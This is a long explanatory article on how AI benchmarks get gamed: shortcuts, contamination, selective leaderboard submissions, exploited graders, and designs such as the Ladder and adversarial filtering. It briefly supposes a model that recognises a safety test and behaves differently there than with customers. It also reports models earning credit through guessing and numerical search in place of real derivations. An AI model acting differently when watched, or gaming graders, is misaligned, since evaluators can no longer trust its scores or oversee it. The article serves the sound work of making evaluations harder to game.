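# Adversarial, out-of-distribution and generative tests of AI models: how to make them hard to game

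## How a model can score well without the ability being tested

Researchers compare artificial intelligence (AI) models mostly by giving them the same test, called a benchmark, and ranking the scores. A benchmark consists of a fixed task, a set of test items and a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this way of comparing models to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed to know whether the projects it funded had made progress. DARPA published data for building the systems and scored every system on data that no builder had seen. Chief executives now tell shareholders how their company's models scored on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions, according to *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max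 Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

Gaming a benchmark means raising a model's score without improving the ability being tested, whether or not anyone intends to. Much gaming is unintentional and results from how researchers usually build test sets.

### What a random split hides

A model learns from a training set, a collection of examples with their correct answers. To check that the model has learned a rule and not just memorised the examples, developers keep some data out of training. They judge the model only by its score on this held-out test set. Usually they create the two sets by splitting one collection at random.

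The statistics behind this are simple. For a model f and n test items, each with an input xᵢ and a right answer yᵢ, the measured error is the average penalty ℓ over the items:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A test is meant to estimate a model's expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is its average penalty over an endless supply of items from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for the measured error to be a fair estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the models, the items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them.

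A random split makes the training and test items resemble each other, which is necessary for estimating performance on new items from the same source. But both sets also share that source's quirks, so a rule that exploits a quirk works as well on the test items as on the training items.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing on images without it, because it had learned locations rather than shapes. Nothing in the training data favoured shape, and counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three rules pass a held-out test with the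 same layout, so the score doesn't show which one a model follows.

This also happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction. The token is a shortcut, which is a cue in the test items that lets a model predict the right answer without the ability being tested.

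### Five routes to a misleading score

Shortcuts are the best-studied way a model can score well without the ability being tested, but there are others, and fixing one often doesn't fix the rest.

1. Shortcuts in the items. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to answer MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, from the options alone, and it got 41% right where guessing gives 10%.
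2. Contamination, the presence of test items, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. When *From Small to Large* showed models only the four answer options of medical exam questions, the strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the missing questions.
3. Repeated tuning or selective submission, where a developer tries many versions against one test and publishes the best. The team behind the Llama 4 models submitted 27 private variants to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, as Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, recount.
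4. Exploiting the grader, meaning whatever turns a model's output into a score: an answer key, a program, a person or another model. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, found that 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited to leading models on hard science problems came from guessing, numerical search and similar substitutes for a derivation.
5. Behaving differently under test. A model that recognised a safety test from its artificial set-up (evaluation awareness) could refuse a request there and carry out the same request for a customer.

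The contamination example does not prove that the models had memorised the questions. Across the twelve models tested in *From Small to Large* (2026), reconstruction rates correlated closely with ordinary multiple-choice accuracy. This could be because the models had memorised the questions, or because they knew enough medicine to work out what four drug names have in common. Still, the first of the three statistical conditions is now hard to guarantee for any public test, because models train on trillions of words of text, much of it from the internet. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls contamination at that scale increasingly inevitable.

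The grader route is easy to confuse with a shortcut, but the weakness is in what the scoring rule checks rather than in the test item. One problem in the study by Ren and colleagues gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. The answer is correct and gets full credit from an answer key, but the model used none of the number theory the problem was meant to test. The study's percentages are rough because an automatic judge produced them. The judge agreed with the labels of PhD-level experts about 75% of the time and caught only 61% of the solutions the experts had flagged, so the true figures are probably higher.

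Another experiment in the same study suggests that the score depended partly on such methods. Telling a model not to use them, and to abstain if it had no valid derivation, cut its accuracy on a hard mathematics subset from 50.6% to 37.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%.

Competition makes models more likely to score well in most of these ways. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It goes back to a 1975 observation about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The problem is especially severe in machine learning because, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out, training a model already consists of optimising a measure. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 concludes that a benchmark measures the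 simplest way to raise scores on it, whatever its name.

### Answering without the premise

The classic demonstration of shortcuts comes from natural language inference. In this task, the model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Researchers valued the task because it seemed to require understanding both sentences and how they relate.

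The best-known dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), has about 550,000 items. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and had them write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) includes one set, written for the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

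| Label | What the worker wrote | The habit behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make a detail vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negate something |

The labels are still fairly easy to guess when the premise is hidden. Workers had to write many sentences and relied on a few patterns. To write a true sentence, they replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or an exact number with "at least". To write a false one, they added a negation or said the subject was sleeping, which contradicts most photo captions because they mostly describe people doing things. The instructions may also have contributed, since their sample entailment included the words "animals" and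 "outdoors", both of which were strong signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured such give-away words by the probability of a label l given that a word w appears in the hypothesis:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would appear with each label about a third of the time. In SNLI, "Nobody" appeared with contradiction 100% of the time and "sleeping" 88% of the time, while "tall" appeared with neutral 93% of the time. Length also helped predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of all hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks were neutral. A classifier given only the hypotheses can learn these patterns from the training set, and they hold equally well in the test set because the same writing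 process produced both.

Both teams trained such classifiers in 2018. The fair comparison is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the commonest label.

| Dataset | Study | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Gururangan and colleagues | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| SNLI | Poliak and colleagues | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI, same genres as training | Gururangan and colleagues | 53.9% | 35.4% |
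| MultiNLI, new genres | Gururangan and colleagues | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| SPR | Poliak and colleagues | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| MPE | Poliak and colleagues | 42.4% | 42.4% |

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets with a classifier that was given only the hypotheses, and it beat the majority baseline on six. Its largest relative gains were on datasets whose hypotheses people had written for the task, such as SNLI and its successor MultiNLI. It gained nothing on MPE, where people only labelled hypotheses taken from existing captions. On SPR, which includes items about whether the subject of a sentence was sentient, the classifier correctly judged that experts were sentient and a campaign was not. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such world knowledge is not strictly wrong, but it means that a good score on SPR is not evidence that a model can infer from a premise.

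None of this proves that ordinary models, which receive both sentences, took the shortcut. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and items that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap is consistent with the models relying on give-away words, though items that a word-counting classifier gets wrong may also be harder to reason about. 72.7% is still far above the one in three expected from guessing, so the models had learned something beyond the shortcut.

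Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy items can create new shortcuts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains the word "no" leaves "no" mostly in neutral or entailed sentences, so a model can then treat the word as evidence against contradiction.

### Shortcuts in current benchmarks

Language models have since taken over some of the crowd workers' job, and their writing also contains patterns that reveal the label. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models from 2023 the original SNLI instructions. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the models' text, compared with 72% on the human-written data. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by saying that people were swimming in a pool, a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in the roughly 134,000 training pairs it generated.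 These results are for unfiltered output, and most dataset builders would filter it.

Medical imaging provides a more worrying case. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of visual understanding without providing the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. This figure somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

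In their second experiment, they trained a small text-only model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On the held-out test set, it beat all the leading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so contamination is an unlikely explanation. The remaining explanation is that the model used text patterns shared by the training and test questions.

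A result like this shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a given model uses it when the whole item is available. Some success on partial items is also legitimate. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that models given only the options sometimes infer the question and then solve it, which takes real knowledge. To allow for this, *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flags an item only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one.

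shash42 argues that a shortcut in a benchmark is a problem even if no model uses it, because once people treat the benchmark as a measure of progress, somebody will optimise against it and find the shortcut. Benchmarks vary a lot in how much shortcuts can raise scores. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) trained a model on the text of test questions, without images, and scored it on questions left out of training. Its accuracy rose by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which builds its questions from templates, but it learned little on MMMU, where questions depend more on specialist knowledge.

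Some tests leave little room for shortcuts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a set of 522 visual tasks with free-form answers, re-tested the strongest model it had tested, GPT-6 Astra, without the images and videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 4 on all three. Most of the 67 were two-way questions, where a guess is often right.

### Three designs for harder-to-game tests

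An adversarial test consists of items that current models get wrong. Its designers either use a model to filter a pool of candidate items (adversarial filtering) or have people write items that fool a model. They do this to exclude items that the model can solve by using a superficial cue as a shortcut.

An out-of-distribution test uses items that differ in a known way from the data a model was trained or tuned on, like the stars and moons in new positions. Geirhos and colleagues ask that such a test have a real shift, a well-defined intended solution and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. White noise, for example, is out of distribution for a photograph classifier but has no right answer. The test is meant to detect repeated tuning as well as shortcuts, since a model that fits one test set too closely should score worse on another.

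"Generative" has two meanings in this field. It can mean that a program or model produces new test items on demand, so there is no fixed list to leak into training data or to tune against. It can also mean that the model being tested writes freely or acts over several steps, instead of picking from a list, and a grader judges the result. Open-ended work removes the cues in answer options. If it imitates real use closely enough, it also makes the model less likely to behave differently under test.

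Chandak and colleagues recommend "generative evaluation", in which models answer without being given options. Their results show why this should be distinguished from using a model to generate test material. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which raised the number of options per question from four to ten and cut the score expected from guessing from 25% to 10%. Yet a classifier that saw only the options scored 39% on the original MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, so its lead over chance grew from 14 to 31 percentage points. The model-written options had made this shortcut worse, and generative evaluation would remove it.

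| Design | Routes it targets |
|---|---|
| Adversarial test | Shortcuts in the items |
| Out-of-distribution test | Shortcuts in the items; repeated tuning |
| Generated test | Contamination; repeated tuning |
| Open-ended scenario | Shortcuts in answer options; behaving differently under test |

The table does not list exploiting the grader, which none of these designs prevents. Open-ended scenarios rely more on the grader, because free text rarely matches an answer key word for word.

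### What makes a test good

A good test must first measure the intended ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as a property of an argument, not of the test alone. They write the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the extra assumptions and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw. Concluding that a model answers 87% of SNLI items correctly requires almost no assumptions, but concluding that it can draw inferences requires assuming that the items cannot be solved any other way. A hypothesis-only baseline tests that assumption.

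A good test also separates models, which depends partly on how many items it has. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) lists adequate statistical power among its four criteria for a benchmark, along with validity, consistent labels and discouraging harmful biases. The standard error of an accuracy p on n independent items is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy on 500 items, this is 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead is little evidence that one model is better than another. A test also fails to separate models when the best scores are all close to the maximum (saturation).

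A test resists gaming if it keeps measuring the same thing after developers know about it, train for it and submit to it repeatedly. Low scores on launch day are therefore weak evidence that a test resists gaming.

A test score should predict how the model will behave in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that a weather benchmark may rank forecasting models well by average error, but a policymaker choosing one to deploy needs scores that reflect the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts.

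## What theory says about repeated and selective submissions

The measured error R̂(f) is a fair estimate of the expected error R(f) only if nobody used the test items to build or choose the model f. Popular benchmarks rarely meet this condition, because developers see their scores, change their models and try again, and many publish only their best result. How far this skews the estimate depends on how developers use the scores.

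### Many models, one test set

In the simplest case, developers fix all k models before anyone sees a score. For one model, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 lies more than ε from its true mean:

Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2ε²n)

With k models there are k chances of a miss that large. The probability of at least one miss is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound:

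Pr(at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k·exp(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a margin that holds for all k scores at once with 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05) / 2n)

For n = 10,000 items and k = 1,000 models, ln(40,000) is about 10.6 and ε is about 0.023, so all thousand scores lie within about 2.3 percentage points of their true values. The margin would be 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because k appears only inside a logarithm. One test set can therefore be used for a huge number of models, as long as nobody chose them by looking at scores.

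### When a score shapes the next submission

Developers on a leaderboard see their scores before they submit again. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied competitions in which teams submit lists of answers to a test with a secret answer key. They write submission t as a function of all earlier submissions and their scores, fₜ = A(f₁, R₁, …, fₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁), where Rᵢ is the score of submission fᵢ. Those scores depend on the test items, so the new submission does too, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it.

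A union bound could still work if it covered every submission the team might have made, but there are far too many. The first submission can get n + 1 different scores on n right-or-wrong items. Each score could lead to a different second submission, which also has n + 1 possible scores. After t rounds there are roughly (n + 1)ᵗ possibilities, and replacing k with that number makes the margin grow roughly with the square root of t.

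This is more than a gap in the proof. Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions that requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists gave.

Each kept list agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, by luck, and the majority vote adds up these small agreements. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). With 1,000 random lists and 10,000 questions, the score is about 57%, an error of 7 points, compared with a margin of 2.3 points for models fixed in advance. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, 4,000 answers counted towards the leaderboard. On another 8,000 that did not count, the final list was no better than a coin toss.

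In ordinary tuning, developers keep the changes that raised the score, drop the others and combine what is left. This is similar in structure to selecting among random answers, although no serious developer submits those.

### How the Ladder limits the damage

Kaggle, the platform that hosted many of these competitions, limited how often teams could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. Rounding that fine doesn't stop the attack. It would have to be coarser than about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, withholds most scores altogether:

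1. The organiser chooses a step size η, for example one percentage point.
2. When a submission arrives, the organiser computes its error on the hidden answers.
3. If the error is lower than the team's best published error by more than η, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best again, and the team learns only that it has made no clear improvement.

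Errors lie between 0 and 1 and every published improvement is about η or more, so the published error can change only about 1/η times, however often the team submits. A short record of when it changed and to what value therefore contains everything the team has learned. This cuts the number of possible submissions from roughly (n + 1)ᵗ to at most 2ᴮ, where B = (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η), which makes the union bound useful again.

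A smaller η makes the published error more precise but reveals more information. With the best choice of η, the leaderboard's error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it again depends on k only through a logarithm. The guarantee is still loose, at about 12 percentage points for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, before any constant factor. It also covers only the best submission so far, which is enough for a ranking.

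In practice the Ladder does better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version without a fixed η, which publishes an improvement only if it exceeds one standard error of the difference from the previous best. Under the random-answer attack, its error was no larger than chance alone would produce among k random lists. They also re-scored 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition, and only a few neighbouring places in the top ten changed. Because that competition had little overfitting, the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to an accurate leaderboard, but doesn't show that it can correct one distorted by overfitting.

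Blum and Hardt add that a developer who uses the score only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best model is already following the Ladder's rule. This may be why later replications of Kaggle and ImageNet tests found less of this kind of overfitting than the worst case allows.

In its simplest form, the Ladder gives every team its own Ladder, so a team with several accounts gets several. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items sufficient for a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt's stricter version avoids this by using one Ladder for each place in the ranking. The simple version's weakness matters for later language-model leaderboards, where companies have been able to enter many variants of a model under different names.

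### Picking the best of several variants

A developer can raise its published score by submitting several variants at once and publishing only the best score, even if it learns nothing from earlier scores. Suppose N variants are equally good and their scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the highest score then exceeds the true value by the following amount.

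| Number of variants | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 20 | 1.87σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

If ten variants each have a true accuracy of 90% and are tested on 500 items, each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the best score would overstate the true accuracy by about 2 points. The overstatement is smaller if the variants take the same test and tend to fail the same items, because their scores then rise and fall together.

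Real variants are seldom equally good. If their true scores have standard deviation σ_true and the test adds noise with standard deviation σ_noise, the observed scores have standard deviation σ = √(σ_true² + σ_noise²). The best of ten still lies 1.54σ above the average. A share σ_true²/σ² of that lead is a real difference, and the remaining σ_noise²/σ² is luck that would vanish in a retest. Disagreements about selective submission are often about whether the real part should count as a distortion.

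### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, whose operators were known as LMArena and now call themselves Arena, has no fixed test items. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

Pr(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

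Arena chooses the strengths θ that best fit all the votes and reports each model's score as 1000 + (400/ln 10)·ln θ. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. Unlike a win rate, this score accounts for the strength of a model's opponents, and it can compare two models that have never been paired but share an opponent. For evenly matched models, the standard error after n votes is about 347/√n, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

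In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered an "Experimental" version customised to win votes, not the version available to the public. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons and added the public version to the leaderboard.

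The same spring, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Besides Meta's 27 private variants, they counted 10 from Google on the main leaderboard and 16 more from Meta on the image leaderboard. They found none from academic labs.

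Singh and colleagues then simulated how much a provider gains by publishing only its best variant. Their summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, but their fuller description of the revised simulation gives about 50 points for twenty. The organisers objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depends entirely on how widely the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. The table above supports the objection. A gain of 100 points from ten draws requires σ ≈ 65, and 50 points from twenty requires σ ≈ 27, whereas voting noise is about 6 points. Nearly all the simulated gain therefore comes from real differences between variants.

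Singh and colleagues also ran a live experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points or more, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, as Arena pointed out in its reply. But a provider that submits two entries can benefit from that noise by keeping the one that scores higher.

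Arena's reply estimated that testing 50 variants gives an advantage of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. Noise alone could plausibly produce an advantage of that size, since 2.25 standard errors of 6.3 points each is about 14 points. Arena does not count any gain beyond noise as bias, because it sees helping a provider find its best model as part of a benchmark's job. It also said that every provider could test variants before release and that it had published this policy in March 2024.

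The organisers are right that luck explains little of the gain. However, the variant that wins the most votes is not necessarily the best model for other uses, as the Maverick episode suggested. Ranking one provider's best of 27 variants against another's only entry is also not a like-for-like comparison. Willison further objected that hiding the other variants' scores deprives readers of useful evidence about how reliably a company builds good models.

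Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every variant's score and to cap the number of variants tested at once, for example at three. Arena adopted neither proposal, but it changed some rules. In June 2025, it began keeping a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving battles, though only 47 were officially retired. In September 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began marking scores based on votes from anonymous testing as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after the model's release.

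Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a variant. A provider that wants a score before full release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. The new rules should prevent another case like Maverick and remove most of the luck in the scores, but providers can still choose the variant that voters like best.

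### Developers who choose what to train on

So far, the developer has only picked among existing models. Two studies from 2026 instead consider a developer that decides what to train for, knowing how the evaluator will compute the score.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) assumes that many tasks matter to society, each with a weight μ, and that the evaluator knows only some of them. In this game, the evaluator first announces how it will pick test tasks and compute the score. The developer then builds the model that it expects to score best, and the evaluator runs the test. The developer gets better at the tasks it expects, without cheating, but it may neglect everything else.

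If the evaluator announces a fixed list that omits some tasks, no scoring rule can guarantee the best outcome for society, because the omitted tasks may be the ones that matter. The evaluator can do better by drawing a task at random from a private list. The developer then has to prepare for every task that it thinks might be on the list, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of, if the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows. The loss to society is at most

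4B · TV(μ, π̃)

where π̃ stands for the developer's beliefs about the test and B for the largest possible gap between two models on any one task. TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the beliefs match society's weights and 1 if they have nothing in common. This is a weaker guarantee than it looks. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the formula adds nothing once the distance reaches 1/4. A developer that expects the private test to resemble last year's public ones will still train narrowly.

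Repeating the test makes the problem worse, because the developer sees which tasks came up. If the evaluator uses k tasks per round, the bound after t rounds is 4B·kt/(kt + |F|), where |F| is the number of tasks that exist. If 1,000 tasks exist and each round uses 10, the bound is informative for 33 rounds. Using 100 per round makes the score about three times as precise, but the bound is then informative for only 3 rounds. Truong and colleagues conclude that an evaluator has to keep adding tasks that its earlier tests missed, since the developer only learns more about the same distribution from new draws. These results assume that the developer maximises its expected score, which depends on beliefs that nobody can observe in a real developer.

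In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) study the more direct strategy of training on the benchmark's data. They treat a multi-task benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Training a model on a task's data corresponds to bribing that voter to put the model first. Social choice theorists call this problem shift bribery, and its difficulty depends on how the benchmark combines task scores into a ranking.

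The study calculates the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. The table gives the median of this number over all models in two existing leaderboards. The mean win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on a task, averaged over all tasks.

| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
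|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Averaging scores is easier to rig because a huge gain on a few tasks can make up for mediocre results on the others. Under the mean win rate, a task counts the same whether the model wins narrowly or by 50 points. If the leader beats nearly every other model on nearly every task, a challenger can overtake it only by doing the same.

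Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under the mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little practical protection, because the result concerns the worst case and good approximate methods exist. The counts in the table assume that training on a task brings the model to first place on that task and changes no other score. A developer needs fewer tasks than the table suggests if practice on one also helps with similar ones, and may need more if its rivals also train on the tasks.

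### What a hidden test set protects

Both studies support making it harder for a developer to know or target the test, most obviously by keeping it secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content (its questions, answer key and scoring thresholds) from its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does). They would hide the content and publish the design. Their model is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

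Secrecy prevents the most direct kinds of gaming. Questions that never appear online can't enter training data by accident, and developers can't tune a model on items they have never seen. Whether secrecy also keeps a benchmark useful for longer is an empirical question.

Hidden questions can still leak. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send it every question, and the developer can record them. Truong and colleagues argue that AI tests need stricter secrecy than the SAT because a server log keeps the whole exam, while a student forgets most of it. An evaluator that has the model's weights can avoid this problem by running the model on its own machines. The random-answer attack showed that published scores also leak information, even to someone who hasn't seen any of the questions.

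Keeping test items secret also does little to prevent gaming once developers know what type of task to expect. The SNLI shortcuts worked just as well on unseen test items. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write new prompts every day, yet Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

They also trained three versions of a small language model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with a language model as grader.

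| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the right type of prompt doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without improving general knowledge, and hiding the exact test prompts would not have prevented this. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ.

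Secrecy also forces outsiders to trust whoever keeps the test. They can't check the answer key, look for shortcuts or see whether the questions suit a particular company's models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) point to Scale AI, whose private leaderboard, SEAL, ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere, two of its customers. A company that sells training data to the developers it ranks has a financial reason to design tests on which its clients do well. It may also favour them by accident if the same people write the training data and judge the answers.

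Bansal and Maini simulated the accidental kind of bias with two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing two such companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new prompts. Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time, while GPT-4o chose that copy 49.3% of the time. The size of the effect may not carry over to human experts, since language models are known to favour their own style. Bansal and Maini report no such effect in the actual SEAL rankings. They recommend that evaluators disclose their business ties with the companies they rank and keep the two sides of the business separate.

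Arena now faces the same conflict of interest. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and by June 2026 this service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). When investors valued the company at $3.1 billion that October, Arena called for a neutral third party to test AI and presented itself in that role (IT之家, 2026, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*). Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can check some of its work, but they can't see the scores of variants that its customers withdrew.

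## Tests built from items that current models get wrong

Adversarial filtering can remove shortcuts that nobody has identified. The designer picks one model as the adversary and drops or replaces items until that model does badly.

### How SWAG replaced its easy wrong answers

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method with a test of common sense. Each question gives the caption of a video clip and the first words of the next caption, and the model picks one of four endings. In one question a woman sits down at a piano on stage. The right ending has her set her fingers on the keys, and a wrong one has her sit on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The right endings come from real captions. A language model wrote the wrong ones, which is cheap but leaves traces of machine writing that a classifier can learn. The filter was meant to remove those traces:

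1. For each caption, the language model writes 1,023 different wrong endings, and nine of them enter the dataset provisionally.
2. The designers split the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. They train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, they look for easy wrong endings, which are those that the classifier scores below the real ending: f(wrong) < f(real).
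5. They swap up to two easy endings per caption for unused ones that the classifier scores higher.
6. They split the captions afresh and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

Because the dataset is split afresh each time, every caption is in the test part at some point. By the end, a classifier trained on most of the dataset should do badly on the rest, even though both parts come from the same source.

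The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length, word choice and how predictable the wording was. Style should not reveal what happens next in a video, so the designers could remove stylistic cues without removing the need for common sense. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then compared each real ending with five of the surviving generated ones, and the designers discarded generated endings that the workers called gibberish or preferred to the real one. The finished dataset had 113,000 questions, which cost about 20 cents each.

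The best model in the study scored 59.2% on SWAG, and a majority vote of five people scored 88%. A simple word-counting classifier that had reached 67% on SNLI scored 29% on SWAG, where guessing gives 25%. But a stronger language model that saw only the endings got about 43% right, so the endings still contained clues to the right answers. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle cues probably remained.

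### BERT, HellaSwag and the limits of a filter

About two months later, Google's language model BERT scored over 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how a model trained on books and Wikipedia had become so good at video captions. They retrained and retested BERT on damaged versions of the questions.

| What BERT saw | Accuracy on SWAG |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7% |
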